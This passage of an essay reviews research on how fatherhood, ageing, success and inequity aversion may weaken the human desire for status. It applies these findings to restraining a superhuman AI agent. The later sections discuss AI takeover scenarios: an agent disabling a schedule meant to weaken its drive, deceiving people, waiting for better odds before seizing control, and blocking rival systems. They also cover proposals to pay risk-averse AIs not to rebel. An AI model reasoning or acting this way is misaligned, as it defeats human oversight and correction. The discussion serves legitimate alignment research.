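Biologists explain such changes with life-history theory, which studies how animals divide limited time and energy among growth, survival and reproduction. In *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone* (2019), Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues distinguish two ways a male can leave more descendants: mating effort, which is finding partners and competing with rivals for them, and parenting effort, which is feeding and protecting the young he already has. He can't spend the same time on both, so natural selection should favor males who switch between them as their circumstances change.

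A simple model shows how large the switch could be. Suppose a man has 10 free hours a week. Spending x hours competing is worth a√x to him, and spending y hours on his children is worth k√y, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. He does best when one more hour would add equally to either, which happens when

x/y = (a/k)²

A man without children has k = 0 and spends all 10 hours competing. Once he has a newborn and k is twice a, he should compete for two hours. If age then halves a, because younger rivals usually beat him, he should compete for about 35 minutes. "Worth" here means surviving descendants. Nobody calculates this, so selection would have to produce the same result through motives that strengthen or weaken at roughly the right times.

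Testosterone may help regulate those motives. In 1990 the biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis to explain hormone changes in birds. A male's testosterone rises when the breeding season begins, surges when another male confronts him, and falls while he is feeding chicks. Grebe and colleagues describe experiments that support a causal role for testosterone. Male sparrows injected with it competed more and fed their young far less often, while a drug that blocks the hormone had the opposite effect. But the pattern does not appear in all birds, and the evidence from zebra finches is mixed.

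### The men of Cebu

Many studies have found lower testosterone in fathers than in childless men. Most measured each man only once, so they could not show whether fatherhood lowered testosterone or whether men with low testosterone were more likely to become fathers.

A study in Cebu City in the Philippines enrolled its participants in 1983 and 1984, before they were born, and has followed them since. *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males* (Gettler, McDade and colleagues, 2011) used saliva samples from 624 of the men, taken at about age 21 and again at about 26. The men gave one sample on waking and one in the evening.

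Among single, childless men who became fathers with partners, the median fall in testosterone was 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening. According to Time, testosterone fell about twice as much in new fathers as in men who stayed single, and men who had found a partner but had no children were in between. The largest falls were in men with a baby less than a month old, whose evening levels dropped by a median of 49%.

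Fathers who said they usually spent three hours or more a day on the physical care of their children had lower testosterone than those who said they spent none.

### What following the same men rules out

Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone* reports that the single men who later became partnered fathers had started with higher testosterone than the others, so low testosterone could not have led them to fatherhood. Ageing alone cannot explain the result either, because all the men were almost the same age.

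But the researchers could not assign men to fatherhood at random, and a new father's life changes in many ways at once. The intermediate result for partnered men without children suggests that having a partner accounts for part of the fall. Sleep and sex may matter too. Gettler, McKenna and colleagues (2012) found larger evening declines in testosterone in fathers who slept beside their children (*Does Cosleeping Contribute to Lower Testosterone Levels in Fathers?*). Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2013) found smaller declines in new fathers who continued to have sex often (*Do Testosterone Declines during the Transition to Marriage and Fatherhood Relate to Men's Sexual Behavior?*).

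The link with childcare is harder to interpret. A man's testosterone at 21 did not predict how many hours he later spent with his children, so men with low testosterone were apparently not choosing to be more involved. However, a larger fall in testosterone after the birth may have led men to become more involved. In 42 fathers, testosterone had not changed half an hour or an hour after they interacted with their children. Any effect of childcare may take weeks, or it may have occurred years earlier, since these men had been fathers for about four years on average.

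The study also measured only a hormone. It did not test whether new fathers argued less, took fewer risks or cared less about their standing, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not know for certain how the fall would affect behavior. The correlation between men's resting testosterone and their aggression is only about 0.07, which means that testosterone accounts for about half of one percent of the differences in aggression between men. A fall of a quarter in testosterone therefore does not imply that ambition falls by the same amount.

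### Replications and failures

The evidence that fatherhood lowers testosterone is mixed. Gettler (2026), in *Biological changes help men prepare for fatherhood*, writes that numerous other teams have confirmed the Cebu findings. But DOAC's *Independent Research & Further Reading* (2026), a guide to the research behind a podcast episode, lists several studies that followed men through fatherhood and found no significant decline. One of these, by Rilling and colleagues (2025), measured 51 first-time fathers at four points and found no overall effect. Another, by Cardenas and colleagues (2023), covered 78 couples, and 55% of the fathers had higher testosterone after the birth than before it.

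Timing might explain some of these failures. A father's testosterone may fall during pregnancy and recover within months of the birth, so a study that takes its second sample late could miss the change. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period*, a review of research on new fathers, reports such recoveries, including one that had begun by the baby's second day. A brief dip would help a father care for a newborn, but it could hardly explain why men compete less for the rest of their lives.

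The average effect is also small. *Challenging the challenge hypothesis on testosterone in fathers* (Meijer, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2019) combined 50 results from 7,080 men. Fathers' testosterone was about 0.22 standard deviations lower than other men's, and better or more involved parenting was associated with a difference of 0.14. Even these figures may be too high, because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Storey and colleagues' early study of eight men found an effect of 2.6 standard deviations. The change over time in Cebu was only 0.11, and Mazur's comparison of 522 men found slightly higher testosterone in fathers. Grebe and colleagues also found lower testosterone in fathers, but only one of their 28 results came from measuring the same men before and after a first birth.

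Two groups in Tanzania offer better support for the idea that care matters more than paternity. Among the Hadza, foragers who spend a lot of time with their children, fathers had much lower testosterone than men without children. Among the Datoga, herders who are often away from their families, fathers and other men had about the same levels. But the Hadza sample included only 25 men, so the true difference could be much smaller.

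Recent work has not settled the matter. *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior*, a 2026 study of first-time fathers, measured testosterone in hair, which reflects a longer period than saliva does. Fathers with less testosterone cared for their babies more sensitively, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and does not show whether one caused the other. In *The dual-hormone hypothesis and first-time fathers’ relationship satisfaction at 3 months postpartum*, Donovan and Corpuz (2025) predicted that high testosterone combined with low cortisol would be associated with the lowest relationship satisfaction, but among their 220 fathers it was associated with the highest.

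Fatherhood probably lowers testosterone somewhat in men who live with their children and help look after them. It is much less certain that the drop lasts or makes the men noticeably less competitive.

### The young male syndrome

The evidence on age is stronger and concerns behavior directly. The psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly called young men's readiness to take risks and fight "young male syndrome". In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence* (1985), they argued that dangerous competition should be most common at the ages when our male ancestors competed hardest to reproduce, and among individuals who seem likely to fail to reproduce.

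Daly and Wilson tested this on homicides in Detroit in 1972. Young, unmarried and unemployed men were greatly overrepresented among both killers and victims. Campbell (1999) notes that Daly and Wilson paid particular attention to apparently trivial quarrels over status, like the pool-table disputes mentioned earlier.

The pair also studied murder victims in the United States in 1975. According to PsyPost's *The evolutionary psychology of mass shootings* (2015), boys and girls of 10 were equally likely to be murdered, but men in their twenties were six times as likely to be murdered as women of that age. In Chicago in 2003, 87% of the 598 homicide victims were male, and 64% were between 17 and 30.

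Violence is an extreme measure of competition, and men's circumstances also change between 20 and 50. The Detroit figures suggest that a man's prospects matter too, since someone with a wife and a job has more to lose in a fight. Violent men may also find it harder to marry or keep a job. And men who remain violent are more likely to die young or go to prison, which leaves a less violent group of older men even if no individual has changed.

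### Whether older people want status less

A man who fights less at 50 may want status less, or he may want it as much as before but seek it through prestige. Strength declines with age, while knowledge, allies and a record of generosity can accumulate, so an older man has good reason to seek status by giving advice. He may also fight less because he already has status. A respected father with a secure job gains little by beating a stranger in a bar fight, though he might fight hard if someone tried to take his job.

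Homicide figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because men would fight less under any of them. Better tests would be to offer a man an honor he could accept without effort or risk, or to threaten the position he already has, since only a man with a weaker desire for status would be indifferent to both. The ageing Ju/'hoansi leader who defeated a campaign to depose him clearly still wanted his position, although he kept it by sharing meat and performing well rather than by force.

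Surveys offer some evidence that the desire for status weakens with age. Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior* describes a study in which younger people prioritized status and play as motives, while older people prioritized comfort and fear. Narcissism, which includes a wish for admiration, is also lower in older adults, according to PsyPost's *Narcissism is lower in older adults compared to younger adults*. But older adults also report that their need for status is slightly better satisfied than young adults do, so some may give status less priority because they have more of it.

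These surveys compare people of different ages at one time, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. People who give status a lower priority can also still care about it, and Anderson and colleagues found that it mattered to people across the age range. The desire for status probably weakens with age on average, but there is no good evidence that it normally disappears.

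### Old men who hold power

Many powerful men are old, which may seem odd if ambition fades with age. Donald Trump began his second term as US president at 78, and Paul Biya won an eighth term as president of Cameroon at 92. Stalin held on to power until he died.

Such cases show that the desire for status does not weaken in everyone, but they are weak evidence about the average man. If 2% of a million older men remained as ambitious as they had been at 25, there would be 20,000 of them, more than enough to fill a country's few leadership positions. Politics also selects for persistence, because a man who loses interest at 50 will not be a candidate at 70.

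Older men also have a better chance of winning. Suppose a man of 25 values high office at 10 but has a 5% chance of getting it, while a man of 70 values it at 4 but has a 50% chance. The expected value of trying is 0.5 for the younger man and 2 for the older one, so the older man has more reason to try even though he wants the office less.

Modern hierarchies differ most from those of baboons in how ageing affects rank. An older male baboon loses his rank because he can no longer win fights, but an older politician can delegate the physical work and keep his money and allies. Institutions can therefore remove part of the limit that an ageing body once set. Any remaining limit has to come from a weaker desire for status, and a man whose desire stays strong can keep competing into his nineties.

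### What is known about women

Most of this research concerns men, and its results do not automatically apply to women. In the American figures for 1975, a woman's chance of being murdered did not change dramatically over her life, with no peak like the one in young men. Campbell proposes that women evolved to be more cautious about dangerous fights because an infant depended more on its mother's survival than on its father's. That would make women less willing to risk injury for status, but not necessarily less interested in it. Anderson and colleagues found that status matters to women as well as men.

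*Hormonal and behavioral responses to an infant simulator in women* reports that testosterone rises in women during pregnancy while it falls in their partners, but that afterward both mothers and fathers have lower levels than people without children. The difference between mothers and childless women may not last. *Testosterone Levels Are Negatively Associated with Childlessness in Males* found that among older Americans, fathers had lower testosterone than childless men, but it found no such link in women. Fathers with more children had higher testosterone than those with fewer, which counts against a simple rule that testosterone falls as families grow.

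None of this shows whether women's desire for status declines with age or motherhood. A mother may compete less for promotion because she has less time, even if she wants it as much as before.

### A limit that needs a trigger

A weaker desire for status would lower b in the inequality b > pL + c + g. Nobody has to impose such a limit, so it could in principle restrain someone who could defeat everyone else. But the desire seems to weaken only through events outside the desire itself, when a man has children and spends time with them or when his body ages.

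Powerful men can avoid the effect of fatherhood. Stalin had children, but a ruler can leave his children to servants, and if the Datoga are a guide, fathers who spend little time with their children may not change much. Success in competition may have led the men of Cebu toward partners and children, but it can also free a ruler from having to look after anyone.

An artificial agent would not go through fatherhood or ageing unless its designers arranged for it. If they copied the status drive of a 20-year-old man but gave the agent no children and no ageing body, nothing would weaken the drive, and it would stay roughly as strong as a young adult's.

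Having someone to care for might limit competition less in a superhuman agent than in a man with 10 free hours. In the model, a man with k = 2a spends two of those hours competing. With 20 hours he would spend four, and an agent that ran enough copies of itself to have 10,000 hours would spend 2,000. Caring for others would still take up four-fifths of the agent's time, but no human could match the hours it spent competing.

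Caring for a child can also give a father new reasons to compete. Meijer and colleagues describe a theory that nurturing a child lowers a man's testosterone, while having to protect the child raises it. The evidence is thin, partly because researchers can't ethically put infants in danger. But an agent that became devoted to particular people might seek less status for itself and fight harder on their behalf, which could still put everyone else at risk.

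Designers could instead schedule the agent's desire for status to weaken after a set number of years. An agent that still wanted status might try to disable the schedule before it took effect, as an ambitious young man might refuse a drug that would make him content with less. The schedule would be safer if the agent also wanted to keep it, but that would require another motive at least as strong as the desire for status.

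Comparing a superhuman agent to a young man may exaggerate how recklessly it would compete. Wilson and Daly expected the most recklessness from men with poor prospects, who have little to lose by taking a dangerous chance. An agent certain of winning would have no need to gamble, so it might pursue status patiently.

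## Whether reaching the top satisfies the desire for status

Ageing and fatherhood weaken ambition, if at all, through changes in a person's life. Success might weaken it more directly, by satisfying the desire for status as a meal satisfies hunger. Someone who has won all the respect she wanted may lose interest in winning more. If so, success could restrain even an agent that wins every contest.

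### Three shapes the desire could take

Suppose every member of a group has a status score from 1 to 7. One woman's desire to raise her own score saturates, meaning that each further point matters less to her. She cares a great deal about moving from 2 to 3 but hardly at all about moving from 6 to 7.

A man who cares only about rank is as content with a score of 5 among people who have 4 as he would be with a 7, because either score puts him first. He can't rise any higher in that group, but he can still lose his place, so he has a reason to watch whoever comes second. He may also start comparing himself with a stronger group, as a town's best chess player does on entering a national tournament.

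Someone else may want the largest possible gap between herself and everyone else. If she has a 6 and everyone else has a 4, she is 2 points ahead. She can widen the gap to 3 points by rising to 7 or by dragging the others down to 3, and either would satisfy her desire equally well. Once she reaches 7, the highest score, she can widen the gap only by pushing others down.

Most people would readily concede first place to a superhuman agent that deserved it, so a desire for rank might be easy to satisfy as long as nobody built a rival machine. An agent that wanted ever more admiration would be more dangerous. The pessimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines one that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so they can feel more adulation than any human has felt.

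### Happier when others have less

In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want high status or higher status than others. In the laboratory, they had students in groups of five rate one another's status from 1 to 7, using invented personality scores. They then falsely told each student that the group had given the student a 4 or a 6, and that the other members had averaged a 4 or a 6. Afterward the 226 students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and the researchers combined the answers into one measure of well-being.

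Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when the others' ratings were low. Students who were the only ones in their group with a 6 felt better than those in groups where everyone had a 6, although the difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). When everyone in a group had the same rating, students with a 6 felt no better than students with a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that people care about their standing relative to others and not at all about its absolute level.

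The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Each comparison involved only 113 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of being well respected among equals. Also, raising a student's own false rating from 4 to 6 raised the status she felt she had by only 0.77 points, while the same change in the others' ratings raised the status she thought they had by 1.00. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 therefore felt slightly less far ahead than students in groups where everyone had a 4, which could have hidden some of the pleasure of a higher rating.

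The researchers had also said that the ratings would help decide who led a later exercise. A student with the only 6 could expect to lead, unlike one who shared that rating with four others. Some students may therefore have been looking forward to being in charge rather than enjoying respect.

### What people would give up to be ahead

In their second study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 people in an online survey to choose between two groups. In group A, the person's own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In group B, everyone else's would average 4, and the person's own status would be between 5 and 3.33, depending on which of seven versions the person saw.

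The researchers used a standard formula from economics to work out how much each version would require someone to care about relative status. It treats the value of a position as

own status / (others' status)^γ

where γ (gamma) runs from 0, for a person who cares only about her own level, to 1, for a person who cares only about the ratio between her level and other people's. With γ = 0.5, a 5 among sixes is worth about 2.04, and so is a 4.08 among fours. Someone who prefers the 4.08 must therefore have a γ above 0.5.

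| Own status in group B | γ at which A and B are equal | Chose B | Expected to be happier in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% | 29% |

The average γ was 0.52 for what people preferred and 0.56 for what they thought would make them happier, so on average they gave relative and absolute status about equal weight. Anderson and Hildreth suspect that some respondents hid how competitive they were.

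In the first row, a person's own status was 5 in both groups. Three-quarters of people still chose the group in which everyone else had less respect, but a quarter chose the group in which everyone else had more, although it put them below average. At the other extreme, 27% were willing to drop to 3.33, which left them below average in either group. The estimate of 0.52 counts the quarter who chose the higher-respect group as 0 and the 27% as 1, so it describes a mixture of people better than it describes a typical one. Some respondents may have clicked at random, which would add people to both extremes, though only 1.8% failed the final attention check.

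The survey also measures the wish not to be behind better than the wish to be far ahead. Group A always put the respondent below the average, and nobody had to choose between a small lead and a large one. People who only wanted to be first, people who wanted the widest possible gap, and people who only wanted to avoid being looked down on would therefore have given many of the same answers. The laboratory experiment has the same limitation, because it gave students only two levels of status.

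Neither study found that the preference for relative status was mainly confined to men or narcissists. If the preference is as common as this suggests, raising everyone's standing will not end status competition, because the same people will still rank below others.

### Settling for a lower place

Earlier research by Anderson, Willer, Kilduff and Brown (2012) on when people prefer lower status seemed to show that people care little about outranking others. Anderson and Hildreth object that it measured the positions people felt obliged to take, not the ones they wanted. The people described earlier, only 55% of whom said they wanted to be at or near the top of their own groups, may also have been reporting the positions they felt obliged to take.

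Both lines of research could be right. A new employee may want to be the most respected person in the office and still ask for a modest rank, because she knows her colleagues expect her to.

Some experiments in the 2015 review by Anderson and colleagues suggest that gaining status may increase people's desire for it, possibly because they come to value respect more once they have enjoyed it. If so, nobody would be satisfied at the top, because each rise would make people want more status.

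Another explanation is that success makes people more confident. Someone who thinks her chances of promotion have improved will try harder for it, although she wants it no more than before. A superhuman agent would already be sure of winning, so success could not make it more confident, but it would compete from the start as boldly as a person does after many victories.

### A gauge that reads only victories

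Hierometer theory explains why confidence should follow status. In *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides describe self-esteem as part of an evolved system that tracks a person's place in a hierarchy and adjusts their behavior to suit it. High status brings many benefits, but competing for it is risky, and one person's gain is often another's loss. People who lack the strength or allies to win will usually do better by giving way. Low self-esteem would encourage them to do so, while high self-esteem would encourage stronger competitors to assert themselves.

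Mahadevan and colleagues illustrate the danger with German fighter pilots in the Second World War. After an armed forces bulletin praised a pilot's record, the aces among his former comrades shot down many more planes and died no more often than before. The others shot down only a few more and died at a higher rate. They would have been better off admitting to themselves that they could not match him.

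An older account, sociometer theory, holds that self-esteem tracks whether other people include and accept a person. When they exclude her, her self-esteem falls and she becomes friendlier to win them back. Status and acceptance seem to affect self-esteem separately, so both theories may be partly right.

In five studies with 2,018 participants, Mahadevan and colleagues found that respect and admiration predicted self-esteem more strongly than education, income and occupation did. In their experiments, raising people's sense of being respected also raised their self-esteem. This supports the claim that self-esteem follows status. Their five hypotheses did not include the other half of the theory, that self-esteem then makes people more or less assertive.

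A simple model shows how such a gauge would work in an agent that never loses. The gauge runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. It moves halfway to 1 after each win and halfway to 0 after each loss, and the agent enters the next contest only if the gauge reads at least 0.5. A man who wins twice has a reading of 0.875, but one loss lowers it to about 0.44, and he backs off. A superhuman agent that keeps winning has readings of 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, and its reading never falls. Although the gauge is part of the agent, it is much closer to an external restraint than it first appears, because it holds the agent back only after a defeat.

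A gauge of acceptance might work better. People can dislike an agent they have no hope of beating, and their dislike would lower the reading. The agent could respond by treating them well, but it could also deceive them about what it was doing.

### A desire that levels off

Economists often represent diminishing returns with a curve. One of the simplest is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

where x is the amount of status and u is how much the agent values having it. The number e is about 2.718. With no status, u is 0. It rises to 0.632 at x = 1, 0.950 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 10, and it never reaches 1. Such a desire is bounded, because no amount of status, however large, is worth more than 1.

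Suppose an agent can keep a sure x = 1 or try for x = 10 and end up with nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.99995, or about 0.50. That is less than the 0.632 that x = 1 is worth, so the agent keeps what it has. With a 99% chance, the attempt is worth about 0.99, so the agent tries. It needs a chance of about 63% to try, whether the prize is x = 10 or x = 1,000. An agent whose desire grew in proportion to x would try for x = 10 at any chance above 10%, and for x = 1,000 at any chance above 0.1%.

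An agent with a bounded desire therefore avoids gambles with a small chance of a large gain, but still pursues gains it is certain to get. If success is certain, it prefers x = 10 to x = 1 and x = 11 to x = 10, because the curve always rises a little. A bounded desire is thus not enough to produce saturation in the everyday sense, in which a person has enough and stops.

Caution might also only delay the attempt, since an agent that does not age can wait for its odds to improve. If its chance of success started at 50% and rose by five percentage points a year, it would pass 63% in the third year. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment* similarly argues that a ruthless AI that is afraid of being caught will wait for a really good plan.

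### Paying AIs not to take over

Even so, a bounded desire could be useful in AIs that are not yet sure of winning. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to have a bounded desire for resources such as money and computing power. An AI that turned out to have harmful goals might then accept a modest payment instead of trying to seize control.

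Consider an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To outbid that prospect, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe them. Forethought recommends the curve

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Let q be the chance that a takeover succeeds and r the chance that people pay what they promised. A successful takeover is worth almost exactly 1, and failure is worth 0, so the AI cooperates for a payment of w dollars if

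r(1 − e^(−0.01w)) > q

In Forethought's main example, q is 50% and r is only 51%, yet $394 is enough. If the AI discounted future money by 10% a year, people could pay this as a wage of about 10 cents a day. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to different probabilities.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
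| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99.9999% | 100% | $1,382 |
| 99% | 98% | none |
| 100% | 100% | none |

A small offer is enough even when a takeover is very likely to succeed, as long as the offer is even more likely to be paid. If the takeover is at least as likely to succeed as the offer is to be paid, no offer is large enough.

The exact curve matters little, because an AI could be 10,000 times less risk-averse and still accept about $3.9 million in the main example. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because the AI would then rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of being paid.

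Forethought argues against expecting an AI to reconsider if it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Such preferences are odd but consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI by offering it a series of bad trades. Repeating a gamble many times does not make it more attractive to the AI. Growing rich does not make the AI more willing to take risks either, since under this formula it accepts the same bets with $1 million as with $1.

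This last property is good for safety but makes the comparison with human contentment misleading. A person who has enough usually stops trying. The AI values each additional dollar less, but it still chooses between gambles for more dollars in the same way. Forethought points out that diminishing utility need not reduce motivation. Rich people work less hard for a dollar because they also dislike effort, and an AI might not.

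Respect is also harder to deliver than money. A company can transfer $394, but it cannot promise that people will sincerely admire an AI, and an AI that wanted admiration might doubt such a promise. The AI could earn real respect by being useful, without a promise from anyone.

### Whether training can make an AI cautious

Experiments so far involve hypothetical choices by language models, mostly about money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, with an expected value of 10, and varied the sure amount they could take instead. GPT-4.1 treated the flip as worth about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Newer models were generally more likely to choose the option with the highest expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading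 models, and Opus 5.5 was so averse to risk that it often refused to choose. More capable models thus need not become risk-neutral, but many have when no one set out to make them cautious.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the caution that Forethought recommends. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their context. The training covered open-ended decisions in areas such as personal finance and charity, but not the menus of numbered options used in the main test.

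The results differed between model families. When the researchers changed the format of the test, the best versions of two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples. For two Gemma models, training on worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted. Dhoot and colleagues mention earlier work in which caution learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomically high stakes. But none of these models had a real chance to take over anything, and researchers cannot safely give them one.

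### When an AI can take what it wants

Byrnes raised his main objection to the proposal with a commenter who favored it, in a discussion of his *Notes on technical alignment*. He argued that once an AI can act in the world without anyone checking, people's offers are worth nothing, because "the AI can take what it wants risk-free". He imagined an AI with 100 copies on 100 servers, each with its own income. It would value an offer of $500 no more than any other source of money.

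The commenter replied that this kind of AI responds to $500 the same way however rich it is. That is true of its choices between gambles, but it does not answer Byrnes, because an AI that can safely take $500 gains nothing by earning it. The commenter also suggested giving the AI control of the account that pays it, so payment would be at least as certain as a successful takeover. This would work only while a takeover carried some risk. If both were certain, the AI would choose the larger prize, and people would already have handed over the account.

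Forethought concedes that an AI nearly certain of success might rebel. It hopes that weaker AIs will come first, and that people can pay them to reveal any harmful goals and help make later systems safe. That is a reasonable plan for the period before a superhuman agent exists. But an agent that could win any contest with humans has, by definition, a 100% chance of success (q), and no payment would satisfy it.

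A bounded desire could still help if the agent also had some reason not to rise. In the inequality b > pL + c + g, saturation shrinks b, the value of the next rise. At x = 10, all the status the agent could still gain is worth only 0.000045 to it, so a faint discomfort at being so far ahead (g = 0.001) would stop it. If the agent's desire grew in proportion to x, the same discomfort would not stop it.

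That discomfort would not stop the agent from protecting what it had. If it thought it had a 99% chance of keeping its position and could raise that to 99.9%, the improvement would be worth about 0.009, or 200 times as much as all the status it had yet to win. An agent with a bounded desire might therefore lose interest in further admiration and still go to great lengths to keep people from building a rival.

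## Children who refuse more than their share

An agent whose desire for status had nearly leveled off would need only a faint discomfort at being far ahead to stop seeking more. Many people seem to feel a similar discomfort when they have more money or other goods than someone else. Someone who gets a bigger bonus than a colleague for the same work may be embarrassed and buy the colleague lunch. Psychologists call the dislike of having more than another person advantageous inequity aversion, and the dislike of having less disadvantageous inequity aversion.

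A dislike of being ahead could restrain even an agent that nobody could punish. In the inequality b > pL + c + g, this dislike adds to g, the inner discomfort of rising, and g grows with the agent's lead. But most of the evidence for this dislike comes from small amounts of candy and money.

### A green handle and a red handle

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children would give up treats to avoid an unequal result. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other across an apparatus with two trays. An experimenter put food treats on the trays, and only one of the children decided what happened to them. If she pulled a green handle, the trays tipped outward and each child got the treats on her own side. If she pulled a red handle, the trays tipped inward, the treats fell into a bowl in the middle, and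 neither child got any.

The researchers randomly assigned the deciders to one of two conditions. In one, the unequal offers gave the decider one treat and the other child four, and in the other these amounts were reversed. Each decider faced 16 offers, of which half were unequal and half gave each child one treat. The equal offers served as a comparison, since a child might pull the red handle just to watch the treats fall. The researchers inferred an aversion to inequality only where children refused unequal offers more often than equal ones. Generosity can't explain a refusal, because the other child loses her treats too.

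The study tested 866 pairs of children, with the child deciding aged 4 to 15, in Boston, Antigonish in Canada, Dakar in Senegal, and villages in India, Mexico, Peru and Uganda. Children refused to get less than the other child in all seven places. They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico. They refused to get more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and began doing so several years after they began refusing to get less.

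A child who turns down four treats because another child would get only one is restraining her own ambition. Refusing to get less shows little of that restraint. The child gives up one treat to stop a rival from getting four, and Blake and colleagues suggest that she may be protecting her status more than defending fairness.

### Whether children learn it

The dislike of being ahead did not appear in all seven places, which suggests that it is not inborn in all children. Blake and colleagues think it may need cultural encouragement because it goes so strongly against immediate self-interest. Western children often see adults share equally, and they may adopt the norm once they are old enough. The Ugandan children attended schools in frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have promoted the same norm. Testing children elsewhere in Uganda would show whether the schools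 made the difference.

Some evidence suggests that part of children's concern for equal shares develops without much teaching. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes experiments in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both items than when each puppet received one, as if they expected equal shares. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* (2025) reports such expectations in four-month-olds. Children may therefore expect equality early and learn only later to give something up for it. According to *Distinct role of the right temporoparietal junction in advantageous and disadvantageous inequity*, many species object to getting less than a partner, but among nonhuman animals only chimpanzees have objected to getting more.

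The age at which this behavior appears is also uncertain. *I had so much it didn't seem fair* (Blake and McAuliffe, 2011) found that American eight-year-olds rejected both kinds of inequality. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) tested 120 Finnish children and found that even five-year-olds would rather throw something away than keep it for themselves. The children were also asked to divide five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, which they could do equally only by throwing one away. The study found no signs that the behavior had evolved to benefit relatives or to earn favors in return.

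Adults can learn in a single session to dislike being ahead. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. At first the participants, 200 Americans recruited online, often rejected offers of 10 cents out of a dollar but seldom rejected 90 cents.

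The participants then made choices on behalf of someone called the Teacher, and after each choice they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. In one group, the Teacher rejected most unequal splits, including those that favored the Teacher. In the other, the Teacher rejected only splits that favored the other side. When the participants went back to playing for themselves, the first group's rejection rate for 90-cent offers had risen by about 15 percentage points relative to the second group's.

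In a second experiment, participants saw the Teacher's preferences only for milder splits, but the first group still became more likely to reject 90-cent offers. They had apparently inferred a general attitude to inequality and adopted some of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second group's Teacher accepted every favorable offer, so that group may have been learning to accept them, which would make the first group's change look larger than it was. The researchers also tested participants immediately after the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether the new attitude would last a week, let alone years among people who didn't share it.

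### A formula for guilt

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple formula for how people value unequal outcomes. For a person who receives x while another receives y, the outcome is worth

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

The first term is what she gets. The second is her distress at having less, which is zero if she is ahead, and the third is her distress at having more, which is zero if she is behind. Researchers often call α envy and β guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is no larger than α, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume 0 ≤ β < 1. A person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find very implausible.

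Suppose she has $10 and can give any amount s, up to $5, to someone who has no say. Economists call this the dictator game. She keeps 10 − s and is ahead by 10 − 2s, so

U = (10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + s(2β − 1)

This rises with s only if β > 1/2. Each dollar she gives away reduces her lead by two dollars, so she gives only if she minds each dollar of her lead at least half as much as she values a dollar of her own. With β = 0.6 she gives away half the money, and with β = 0.4 she gives nothing.

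Refusing four treats takes far more guilt. Accepting the 4–1 split is worth 4 − 3β and refusing it is worth 0, so a child should refuse only if

β > 4/3

Refusing the larger amount x when the other person would get y requires β > x/(x − y), which is never less than 1, and the model does not allow β to be that large. By contrast, a child should refuse the 1–4 split whenever 1 − 3α < 0, or α > 1/3.

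The model's kind of guilt therefore can't explain what the children in Boston, Antigonish and Uganda did. Some of them may dislike being ahead far more than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible. More likely, they also followed a rule that both children should get the same, or wanted to look fair.

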